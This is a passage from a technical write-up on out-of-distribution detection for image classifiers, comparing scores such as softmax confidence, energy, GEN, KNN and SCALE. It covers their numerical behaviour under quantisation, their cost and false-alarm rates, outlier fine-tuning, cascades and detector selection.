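The other two scores don't need large tables either when the logits have only 8 bits. The difference between any logit f_i and the maximum logit m then has 256 possible values, so a table of 256 exponentials covers every case. Let S be the sum of exp(f_i − m) over all classes. Softmax confidence is 1/S, so the device flags an image if S ≥ 1/τ. Negative energy is m + log S, so the device flags an image if S ≤ exp(τ − m). A second table can hold exp(τ − m) for each of the 256 possible values of m. At four bytes per entry, the two tables take 2 KB, and the device never computes an exponential, a logarithm or a division.

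### Models that return only probabilities

Some services and exported models return only probabilities, which rules out energy and the max logit but not softmax confidence or GEN. An engineer who has the model file can usually fix this by exporting it again without the final softmax. The predicted classes stay the same, and the program can still compute the probabilities from the logits.

An engineer who uses somebody else's service can't do this. The operator could return m and r with each answer, which would add eight bytes and let the engineer use any of the three scores.

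Rounded probabilities limit softmax confidence too. TensorFlow Lite, a common tool for running models on small devices, stores 8-bit softmax outputs in steps of 1/256. The highest possible value is 255/256, or 99.6%, so a detector can't distinguish a confidence of 99.7% from one of 99.99%. On CIFAR-10, where most familiar images have a confidence close to 1, a large share could get the same score.

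### Rounding and ties

Softmax confidence can round to exactly 1 in floating-point arithmetic. Suppose the top logit exceeds a single rival by a gap g and all the other logits are negligible. Softmax confidence is then 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + exp(−g) rounds to 1 once g is above about 17, so the computed confidence is also 1. In 16-bit arithmetic, this happens once g is above about 8.

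| Gap to the only rival | Confidence, 32-bit | Confidence, 16-bit | Ambiguity r, computed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.00012 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 0.000000015 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.000000002 |

Every input past the limit gets the same score, so the detector can't rank a familiar input with a gap of 20 above an unfamiliar one with a gap of 18. The limit rises with the number of rival classes. With 999 equal rivals, the gap has to reach about 23.5 before a 32-bit confidence rounds to 1.

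Gaps of this size occur in practice. The CIFAR-10 picture from Liu's energy paper had a negative energy of 11.19. If its ten logits average zero and the nine lower ones are equal, the gap between the top logit and the others is 12.4, and the softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1 in 16-bit arithmetic.

Taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't help, because log 1 is 0. Subtracting the max logit from the computed negative energy fails too, since 18 + 0.000000015 rounds to 18. The program has to leave the top class out of the sum before any rounding against 1 takes place:

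s = Σ exp(f_i − m) over every class except the top one, and r = log(1 + s)

Most numerical libraries have a function, usually named log1p, that computes log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny. The error analysis in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* implies that using this function keeps the relative error in r small, even when r is close to zero.

For ranking, log s is simpler still. It equals the log-sum-exp of the other logits minus the top logit. Its negative, −log s, is the log odds of the top class, log[p / (1 − p)], and would be 5, 9, 18 and 20 in the table. Ranking by −log s gives the same order as exact softmax confidence, without the ties caused by rounding to 1.

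These ties affect AUROC more than they affect a deployed detector, whose threshold is normally well below 1. But if more than 95% of familiar inputs have a computed confidence of exactly 1, the threshold meant to pass 95% of them is also 1. A detector that flags scores at or below its threshold would then flag every input.

Rounding affects energy less. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, so only very similar inputs tie. Overflow is a greater danger if the program doesn't subtract the max logit first. The largest 16-bit floating-point number is 65,504, or about exp(11.09), so the sum for Liu's CIFAR-10 picture would be too large to store. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before computing any score avoids the overflow and adds almost no time or memory, but it can't restore detail already lost in the 16-bit logits.

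### Thresholds after quantisation or fine-tuning

Each version of a network needs its own threshold. Suppose an engineer sets a max-logit threshold of 7.0 to pass 95% of familiar images, and quantisation then shrinks every logit by 5%. The predicted classes don't change, so an accuracy test won't detect the problem. But a familiar image with a max logit of 7.2 now scores 6.84, and the detector flags it as unfamiliar.

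If rounding changes no logit by more than ε, the max logit and the energy each change by at most ε. The log of softmax confidence is the max logit plus the energy, so it can change by up to 2ε. If every logit shifts by ε in the same direction, the energy changes by the full ε, but softmax confidence doesn't change.

The energy detector's decision on an input therefore stays the same if the input's score is more than ε from the threshold. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, prove a similar condition for search systems. The top result is certain to stay first after quantisation only if it leads the second by more than twice the largest rounding error. They found that quantisation changed 14% to 46% of the top search results in models whose classification accuracy stayed the same. They argue that classifier training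 separates the correct class from the others, but nothing similarly separates the best search result from the second best. Ordinary training doesn't move familiar inputs away from a detector's threshold either, so quantisation may change the detector's decisions more easily than the classifier's.

Measurements on classifiers also suggest that checking accuracy alone is not enough after quantisation. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), converting a ResNet-50 to 8-bit reduced its accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5%. A Wide ResNet-50 lost only 1% to 2% of its accuracy, but its AUC fell by 8%. AUC here measures how well the model's outputs rank the test images for the classification task itself. The paper recommends recalibrating the Wide ResNet-50 and a vision transformer after quantisation.

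Quantisation can change familiar and unfamiliar scores by different amounts. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examines confidence scores from vision-language models. In a successful 8-bit conversion, which lowered accuracy by at most 2%, the gap between the average familiar and unfamiliar scores widened from 1.29 to 1.53. In a harsher conversion, both groups' scores fell and overlapped more. A wider gap may improve detection, but a threshold set before quantisation can still be wrong for the new scores.

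*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) compares both scores on the language model LLaMA-7B without fine-tuning. The familiar inputs were sentences from film reviews. The figures appear to be AUROCs.

| Number format | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 16-bit | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| 8-bit | 87.4% | 22.8% |

After quantisation, softmax confidence lost about three points of AUROC. Energy's AUROC was already below 50%, which is worse than chance, and it fell further. Random rounding noise would normally move an AUROC towards 50%, so the 8-bit conversion seems to have shifted the energies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs systematically. We can't tell how common this is from one model and one set of familiar inputs, but it is a reason to recheck the choice of score as well as the threshold.

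Fine-tuning can cause the opposite error, in which the detector accepts an unfamiliar input as familiar. Further training with cross-entropy tends to widen the gaps between logits. If every logit grows by 10%, an unfamiliar image's max logit rises from 6.5 to 7.15 and passes the old threshold of 7.0. Softmax confidence also changes, because it depends on the gaps between logits.

To reset the threshold, the engineer repeats the original procedure on the new version, using the hardware and number format of the real system. This takes seven seconds with 1,000 held-out familiar images at 7 milliseconds each. With that many images, the true false-alarm rate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of the intended 5%.

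## When is a slower detector or extra training worth its cost?

A slower detector is worth using when the false alarms or misses it prevents would cost more than the extra computation, which is often the smaller expense. But slower detectors aren't reliably better, and some beat the energy score by a wide margin on one network but do worse than it on another. Training with examples of unfamiliar inputs can help more than changing the score and adds no time per input, but it requires suitable examples and control over the training.

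### Reshaping the features before computing energy

ReAct and SCALE modify the features that enter the last layer, recompute the logits and take their energy. The classifier can still use the original logits for its prediction.

ReAct caps every feature at a fixed limit, based on the values that familiar images produce. An unfamiliar image sometimes produces a few very large features but lacks most of the evidence for any class. Suppose a class's logit is the sum of three features. A familiar image with features 2, 2 and 2 gets a logit of 6, and an unfamiliar one with 1, 1 and 9 gets 11. A cap of 2 lowers the unfamiliar image's logit to 4 and leaves the familiar one's at 6.

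SCALE multiplies all of an image's features by a single factor, exp(Q/Q_top). Q is the sum of all the features and Q_top is the sum of the largest ones, such as the top 10%. If the top 10% make up half of the total, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. If they make up 80%, it is exp(1.25), or about 3.5. The scaling widens the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar images when the familiar ones spread their activity over more features.

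Either method computes the last layer a second time, which is a tiny share of the network's work, and the detector stores only a few settings.

### Changing the input

ODIN computes softmax confidence at a high temperature, then works backwards through the network to find how each pixel affects that confidence. It changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the confidence and runs the network again. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

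The backward pass and the second forward pass account for nearly all of the extra time. The backward pass also needs extra memory, because the device must keep every layer's intermediate results until the pass finishes. Many chips designed only to run trained networks don't support backward passes, so ODIN can't run on them.

### Measuring distances between features

The Mahalanobis detector fits a Gaussian to each class's training features, with one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes. It scores an input with features z by the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

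d(x) = min_i (z − μ_i)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_i)

GEM, the score that Morteza and Li proposed, uses the same distances but combines them with a log-sum-exp instead of taking the smallest.

Pasarkar and Dieng describe the computation such methods need as proportional to K × D², for K classes and D features. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, that is 4.2 billion multiplications, about as many as ResNet-50 itself performs. When the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, a programmer can avoid most of them by writing Σ⁻¹ as AᵀA, which turns each distance into the ordinary squared distance between Az and Aμ_i. The program can compute every Aμ_i in advance, so each input needs one multiplication by A and 1,000 simple distances, about 6 million multiplications in total.

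The nearest-neighbour detector, KNN, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the features of the training images and scores an input by the distance to its k-th nearest stored neighbour. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, and a network such as ViT-B/16 produces 768 features for each. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these features take up 3.9 GB (1.28 million × 768 × 4 bytes). ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per image, which take up 10.5 GB, and comparing an input with every stored image takes 2.6 billion multiplications.

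Most of that store may be unnecessary. Liu and Qin cite ImageNet results from an earlier paper for a version of KNN that keeps a random 1% of the training images. Average AUROC fell only from 85.0% to 84.6%, and time per image fell from 10.3 milliseconds to 7.0, the same as for softmax confidence. Using this version would shrink the ResNet-50 store to about 105 MB.

Pasarkar and Dieng's own detector, the Vendi Novelty Score, also works with 1% of the training data. It estimates how much an input would add to the diversity of each class's features, using one main direction per class. The computation it needs is proportional to K × D, like that of the last layer.

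ViM finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures how much of a new image's feature vector lies outside them. It scales the length of this residual to match the typical size of the logits and subtracts the result from negative energy. An image with large logits can therefore still score as unfamiliar if its residual is large. For 2,048 features, the projection takes at most 4.2 million multiplications, a thousandth of ResNet-50's total.

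Liu and Qin's detector, fDBD, measures how far the features would have to move for the classifier to change its answer. Let w_top be the weight vector of the predicted class. The distance to the boundary with class c is:

D_c = (f_top − f_c) / ‖w_top − w_c‖

This formula compares only two classes at a time. A third class might score highest before the features reach class c's region, so D_c can underestimate the true distance to that region, but it is exact for the nearest boundary. The detector averages D_c over every class except the top one, then divides by the distance between z and the mean training feature. Liu and Qin divide by this distance because features far from the mean tend to be far from the boundaries too, whether or not the input is familiar. Dividing by it raised the AUROC on iNaturalist from 90.5% to 93.7%.

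The numerators in fDBD are gaps between logits, as in the LogitGap score. If all the weight vectors are equally far apart, fDBD is LogitGap divided by the features' distance from the mean. An engineer can compute the distances between weight vectors in advance and store them in 4 MB for 1,000 classes. Each input then needs only about K + D simple operations.

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, fDBD and KNN both had an average AUROC of 94.2%, against 91.8% for energy. fDBD and energy each took 0.53 milliseconds per image, while KNN took 1.95. These 2024 timings come from a Tesla T4, an older GPU, so they are a poor guide to today's speeds. Some of the paper's ImageNet timings are also doubtful. It lists 7.05 milliseconds for ODIN and 7.04 for softmax confidence. That difference is too small to include the backward pass ODIN uses to change the input, so the ODIN figure probably excludes that step.

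### Time and accuracy on four networks

Gursoy and Mansard's October 2026 comparison is more recent, but it doesn't include fDBD or the Mahalanobis detector. The times below are for a whole CIFAR-10 benchmark on one H100 GPU, including any setup. The other columns give AUROC for ImageNet networks, averaged over near and far unfamiliar inputs.

| Detector | Time | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
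|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 25.6 s | 80.6% | 87.1% | 79.8% | 81.5% |
| Energy | 26.9 s | 82.7% | 92.1% | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| CADRef | 32.5 s | 88.0% | 90.0% | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| ReAct | 37.8 s | 85.5% | 83.6% | 77.5% | 81.9% |
| ODIN | 39.1 s | 82.1% | 89.4% | 70.2% | 70.7% |
| SCALE | 40.7 s | 88.9% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 70.7% |
| ViM | 46.1 s | 82.4% | 90.2% | 84.9% | 84.2% |
| GEN | 84.8 s | 83.3% | 92.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
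| KNN | 380.4 s | 80.6% | 90.3% | 82.5% | 80.5% |

Slower detectors are not consistently more accurate. ODIN took 45% longer than energy and had a lower AUROC on all four networks. SCALE was the best detector on ResNet-50, six points ahead of energy, but was worse than energy on both transformers. One likely reason is that transformer features can be negative, so the ratio of sums in SCALE no longer measures how widely the activity is spread.

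KNN took 14 times as long as energy, and GEN beat KNN on every network using only the softmax probabilities. GEN was also slow, but mostly because of its code, so it is worth trying before a nearest-neighbour search. KNN's time may also reflect the program more than the method, since the CIFAR-10 store holds only 50,000 images, while ImageNet's is about 26 times as large.

An average across test sets can hide where a detector works well. On ResNet-50, KNN reached an AUROC of 97.1% for textures, against 88.7% for energy and 87.6% for GEN. On SSB-hard, whose images resemble ImageNet's classes, KNN reached only 62.6%, against about 72% for the other two. A nearest-neighbour search could therefore suit a factory camera used to detect strange surfaces, but not an app for detecting unknown dog breeds. Distances between features also worked much better than either basic score in Shah's test on apple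 leaves and flowers.

CADRef had the highest average over the four networks, 87.1%, and took only 21% longer than energy. It measures how an image's features differ from the average for the predicted class, and uses the last layer's weights to combine the differences. Like KNN and ViM, it needs the training images during setup. Processing 1.28 million images at 7 milliseconds each takes two and a half hours, which is a short wait for an engineer who has the images, but someone who has downloaded a finished network often doesn't have them.

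The feature-based detectors lose their advantage on images altered to fool the classifier. Averaged over the four networks, the AUROC was 59.3% for CADRef, 58.8% for ViM and 57.8% for KNN, compared with 61.0% for energy. Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore for this case. It runs the network on the original image, a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy, then combines energy with measures of how fragile and how consistent the predictions are. It reached 65.8% on the altered images, but its CIFAR-10 run took 65.4 seconds. On ordinary unfamiliar images, it averaged 82.7%, below GEN's 86.2%.

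The deadline for each result can matter more than total computing time. A service that sorts photographs overnight can use a detector that doubles the work, but a robot that must react to each camera frame within 33 milliseconds cannot use a detector that takes 40, however accurate it is.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a service receives a million photographs a day, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its operator wants to catch 95% of those. Gursoy and Mansard use OpenOOD's version of FPR95, which is the share of familiar images flagged at that catch rate. On ResNet-50 with iNaturalist, the share is 31.34% for energy and 43.34% for softmax confidence. The 999,000 familiar photographs would therefore produce about 313,000 false alarms a day with energy and 433,000 with softmax confidence.

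The next table repeats the calculation for other detectors and assumes that a person spends five seconds on each alarm.

| Detector | Familiar images flagged | False alarms per day | Correct alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.34% | 433,000 | 1 in 457 | 603 |
| KNN | 40.78% | 407,000 | 1 in 430 | 567 |
| Energy | 31.34% | 313,000 | 1 in 331 | 436 |
| GEN | 26.11% | 261,000 | 1 in 276 | 364 |
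| SCALE | 9.51% | 95,000 | 1 in 101 | 133 |

Replacing energy with SCALE would save about 303 hours of review a day. At 7 milliseconds each, a million images take about two hours of GPU time. Even if SCALE doubled that, the two extra GPU hours would cost far less than the review time it saves.

Choosing SCALE would be a mistake on ViT-B/16, where it flags 86.74% of familiar images and GEN flags 22.94%. At a million familiar images a day, SCALE would wrongly flag about 867,000 and GEN about 229,000, so testing the detectors on the actual network is more useful than getting a faster GPU.

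Even SCALE's 95,000 false alarms are too many for most organisations, because unfamiliar photographs are so rare in this example. The operator would have to accept more misses or use a cheaper response than human review, such as asking the user for another photograph. If a false alarm costs almost nothing, using a slower detector to prevent some of them saves much less.

### Fine-tuning with outliers

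Ordinary cross-entropy contains no term that raises the energy of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues add one by continuing to train a finished classifier on its usual images together with outliers, which are images from none of its classes. The loss is:

L = cross-entropy + 0.1 · L_energy

L_energy = mean of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over familiar images + mean of max(0, m_out − E(x))² over outliers

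Each part of L_energy is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows with the square of the distance past it on the other. For CIFAR-10, the loss penalises familiar images with an energy above m_in = −23 and outliers with an energy below m_out = −5.

The paper's CIFAR-10 picture had an energy of −11.19 before this training, so its penalty would be (−11.19 + 23)², or about 139. An outlier with the house number's energy of −7.11 would have a penalty of (−5 + 7.11)², or about 4.5. The familiar image's energy would have to move much further than the outlier's to bring its penalty to zero. Because these penalties act directly on the energy, they constrain the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not.

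The table shows the average share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. It includes Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that uses the same outliers but trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class for them.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.04% | 80.41% |
| Energy | 33.01% | 73.60% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.08% | 54.04% |
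| Softmax confidence after Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 58.10% |
| Energy after energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 47.55% |

If a million inputs included 1,000 unfamiliar ones and these CIFAR-10 rates applied, each detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms. Softmax confidence would miss 510 unfamiliar inputs, energy would miss 330, and the fine-tuned network would miss 33.

On CIFAR-10, training with outliers lowers the rate by 30 to 43 points. Switching from softmax confidence to energy lowers it by only 18 points without outliers and 5 points with them.

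The fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU, with ten passes through the training data at 34 seconds each. Trying a dozen pairs of margins would take a little over an hour. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network would take much longer, since ImageNet has 26 times as many training images and they are larger. Accuracy hardly changed. The classifier's error rate fell from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, the detector uses the ordinary energy score, so it does no extra computation per input, but it needs a new threshold.

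Finding the outliers is harder. Liu and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of pictures from the web, and removed those that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. The collection probably contains many scenes and textures like those in the tests, so a system may do worse than the 3.32% on inputs its outliers don't cover. The collection's creators withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive content, and a clinic or factory would need its own outliers anyway.

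The benefit also varied between tests. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning cut the share of house-number images accepted from 85.82% to 28.97%, but the share of iSUN scenes accepted fell only from 81.04% to 67.23%. The Mahalanobis detector accepted 26.10% of the iSUN images without any outlier training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once.

An engineer without outliers can make artificial ones. In *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) paste a patch from one training image onto an image of a different class, then add effects such as noise, fog or blur. They train the classifier to put the results in an extra "reject" class. The pasting step is the same as in CutMix, but the label is different.

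With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, this method detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.7%. Liu's fine-tuned network reached 95.4% on the same datasets, although the networks differ. The outliers are artificial, so they don't have to be collected, and the detector needs no extra pass per input. But house numbers look very unlike CIFAR-100 pictures, so this is one of the easier tests.

### Running the slow step only when needed

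A cascade computes a fast score for every input and runs a slower detector only on the doubtful ones. If the first step takes time t₁, the second takes t₂, and a share p of inputs goes through both steps, the average time per input is t₁ + p·t₂.

The false-alarm rates above can be used to estimate p. On ResNet-50 with iNaturalist, an energy threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images also flags 31% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar images are rare, the second detector runs on about 31% of inputs, which saves about 69% of its computing time. With energy on ViT-B/16, it would run on 84% of inputs, saving only 16%. GEN would be a better first step there because it flags 23%.

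The 5% of unfamiliar images that pass the first step don't reach the second detector. If the second detector would also catch 95% by itself, the two together catch between 90% and 95%. A cascade also doesn't save memory, since a nearest-neighbour detector must keep its full store in memory even if it searches only occasionally.

A related design uses the score to choose between two classifiers. *EBJR* (Akbari and Banitalebi-Dehkordi, 2021) first runs a small, fast network and computes its negative energy. If the value is below a threshold, the input goes to a larger, more accurate network. Neither network needs retraining, and an operator can adjust the balance between speed and accuracy by moving the threshold.

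Suppose the small network takes 1 billion operations per input, the large one takes 8 billion, and 20% of inputs go to both. The average is 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 billion operations, 68% less than running the large network every time. If more than 87.5% of inputs needed the large network, the combination would use more operations than the large network alone.

Akbari and Banitalebi-Dehkordi tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Caltech-256, and reported a better balance of accuracy and computation than earlier methods that adapt the work to each input. They also proposed a small network that learns only the most common classes and an "other" class. They left "other" out of the energy sum because a high logit for that class is a reason to use the large network.

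They argue for energy because it follows the density of the small network's training data, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will. A router also has to find inputs that the small network will get wrong, while an out-of-distribution detector has to find unfamiliar ones. Softmax confidence is usually better at finding errors, so an engineer building such a system should test both scores.

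A system that routes inputs from a smaller network to a larger one needs a detector on the larger network too. If neither network has a class for foxes, sending a fox to the larger one uses more computation and still gives a wrong answer.

### Choosing detectors under a budget

The best detector changes with the data, and Wisell and Sekeh (2026) address this problem in *SABRE*. They tested nine detectors on CLIP models and found that some ranged from excellent to worse than chance, depending on the data. The table gives AUROC on one CLIP model, first with everyday photographs as the familiar data and then with microscope images of bowel tissue.

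| Detector | Photographs, iNaturalist unfamiliar | Tissue, other tissue types unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 87.9% | 29.9% |
| Energy | 98.5% | 43.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.1% | 79.6% |

SABRE uses language models to choose up to three detectors for each image. One model picks the next detector or ends the selection, and another summarises the evidence so far. The system also measures each detector's AUROC, A, on a small labelled sample of deployment data and gives the detector a weight of max(0, 2A − 1). A detector with an AUROC of 74% gets a weight of 0.48, and one at or below 50% gets zero. The system puts the chosen detectors' scores on a common scale and takes their weighted average as the final score.

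Wisell and Sekeh compared several ways of combining the detectors on the tissue images:

| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The best detector alone | 1.0 | 79.9% |
| Random choice, measured weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| SABRE's choice, measured weights | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine, measured weights | 9.0 | 78.7% |
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6% |

SABRE reached 97% of the full weighted set's AUROC with fewer than a third of the detector runs. But choosing detectors at random worked just as well, so the benefit came from the measured weights, not the language models' choices. The weights remained useful with only 50 labelled images. With a limit of one detector per image, SABRE's AUROC was 73.4%, and raising the limit from two to five added only about one point.

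The budget counts detector runs, not time, so it leaves out the computation used to choose detectors. The model that picks them has 8 billion parameters and may write up to 96 tokens, or word fragments, for each choice. That takes about 1.5 trillion operations, roughly forty times as many as the CLIP model needs to process the image. Most of the detectors need far less than either, and skipping six detector runs saves less computation than one choice uses. SABRE can skip the language models for images that look clearly familiar, which lowers the average time but slightly reduces accuracy.

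A simpler option is to run all nine detectors on the labelled sample once, then use only the one with the highest AUROC. The five detectors that received positive weights on the tissue images all had AUROCs between 75% and 80% in the main comparison. Picking the top one would therefore have done about as well as SABRE or better, with one detector run per image and no language model.
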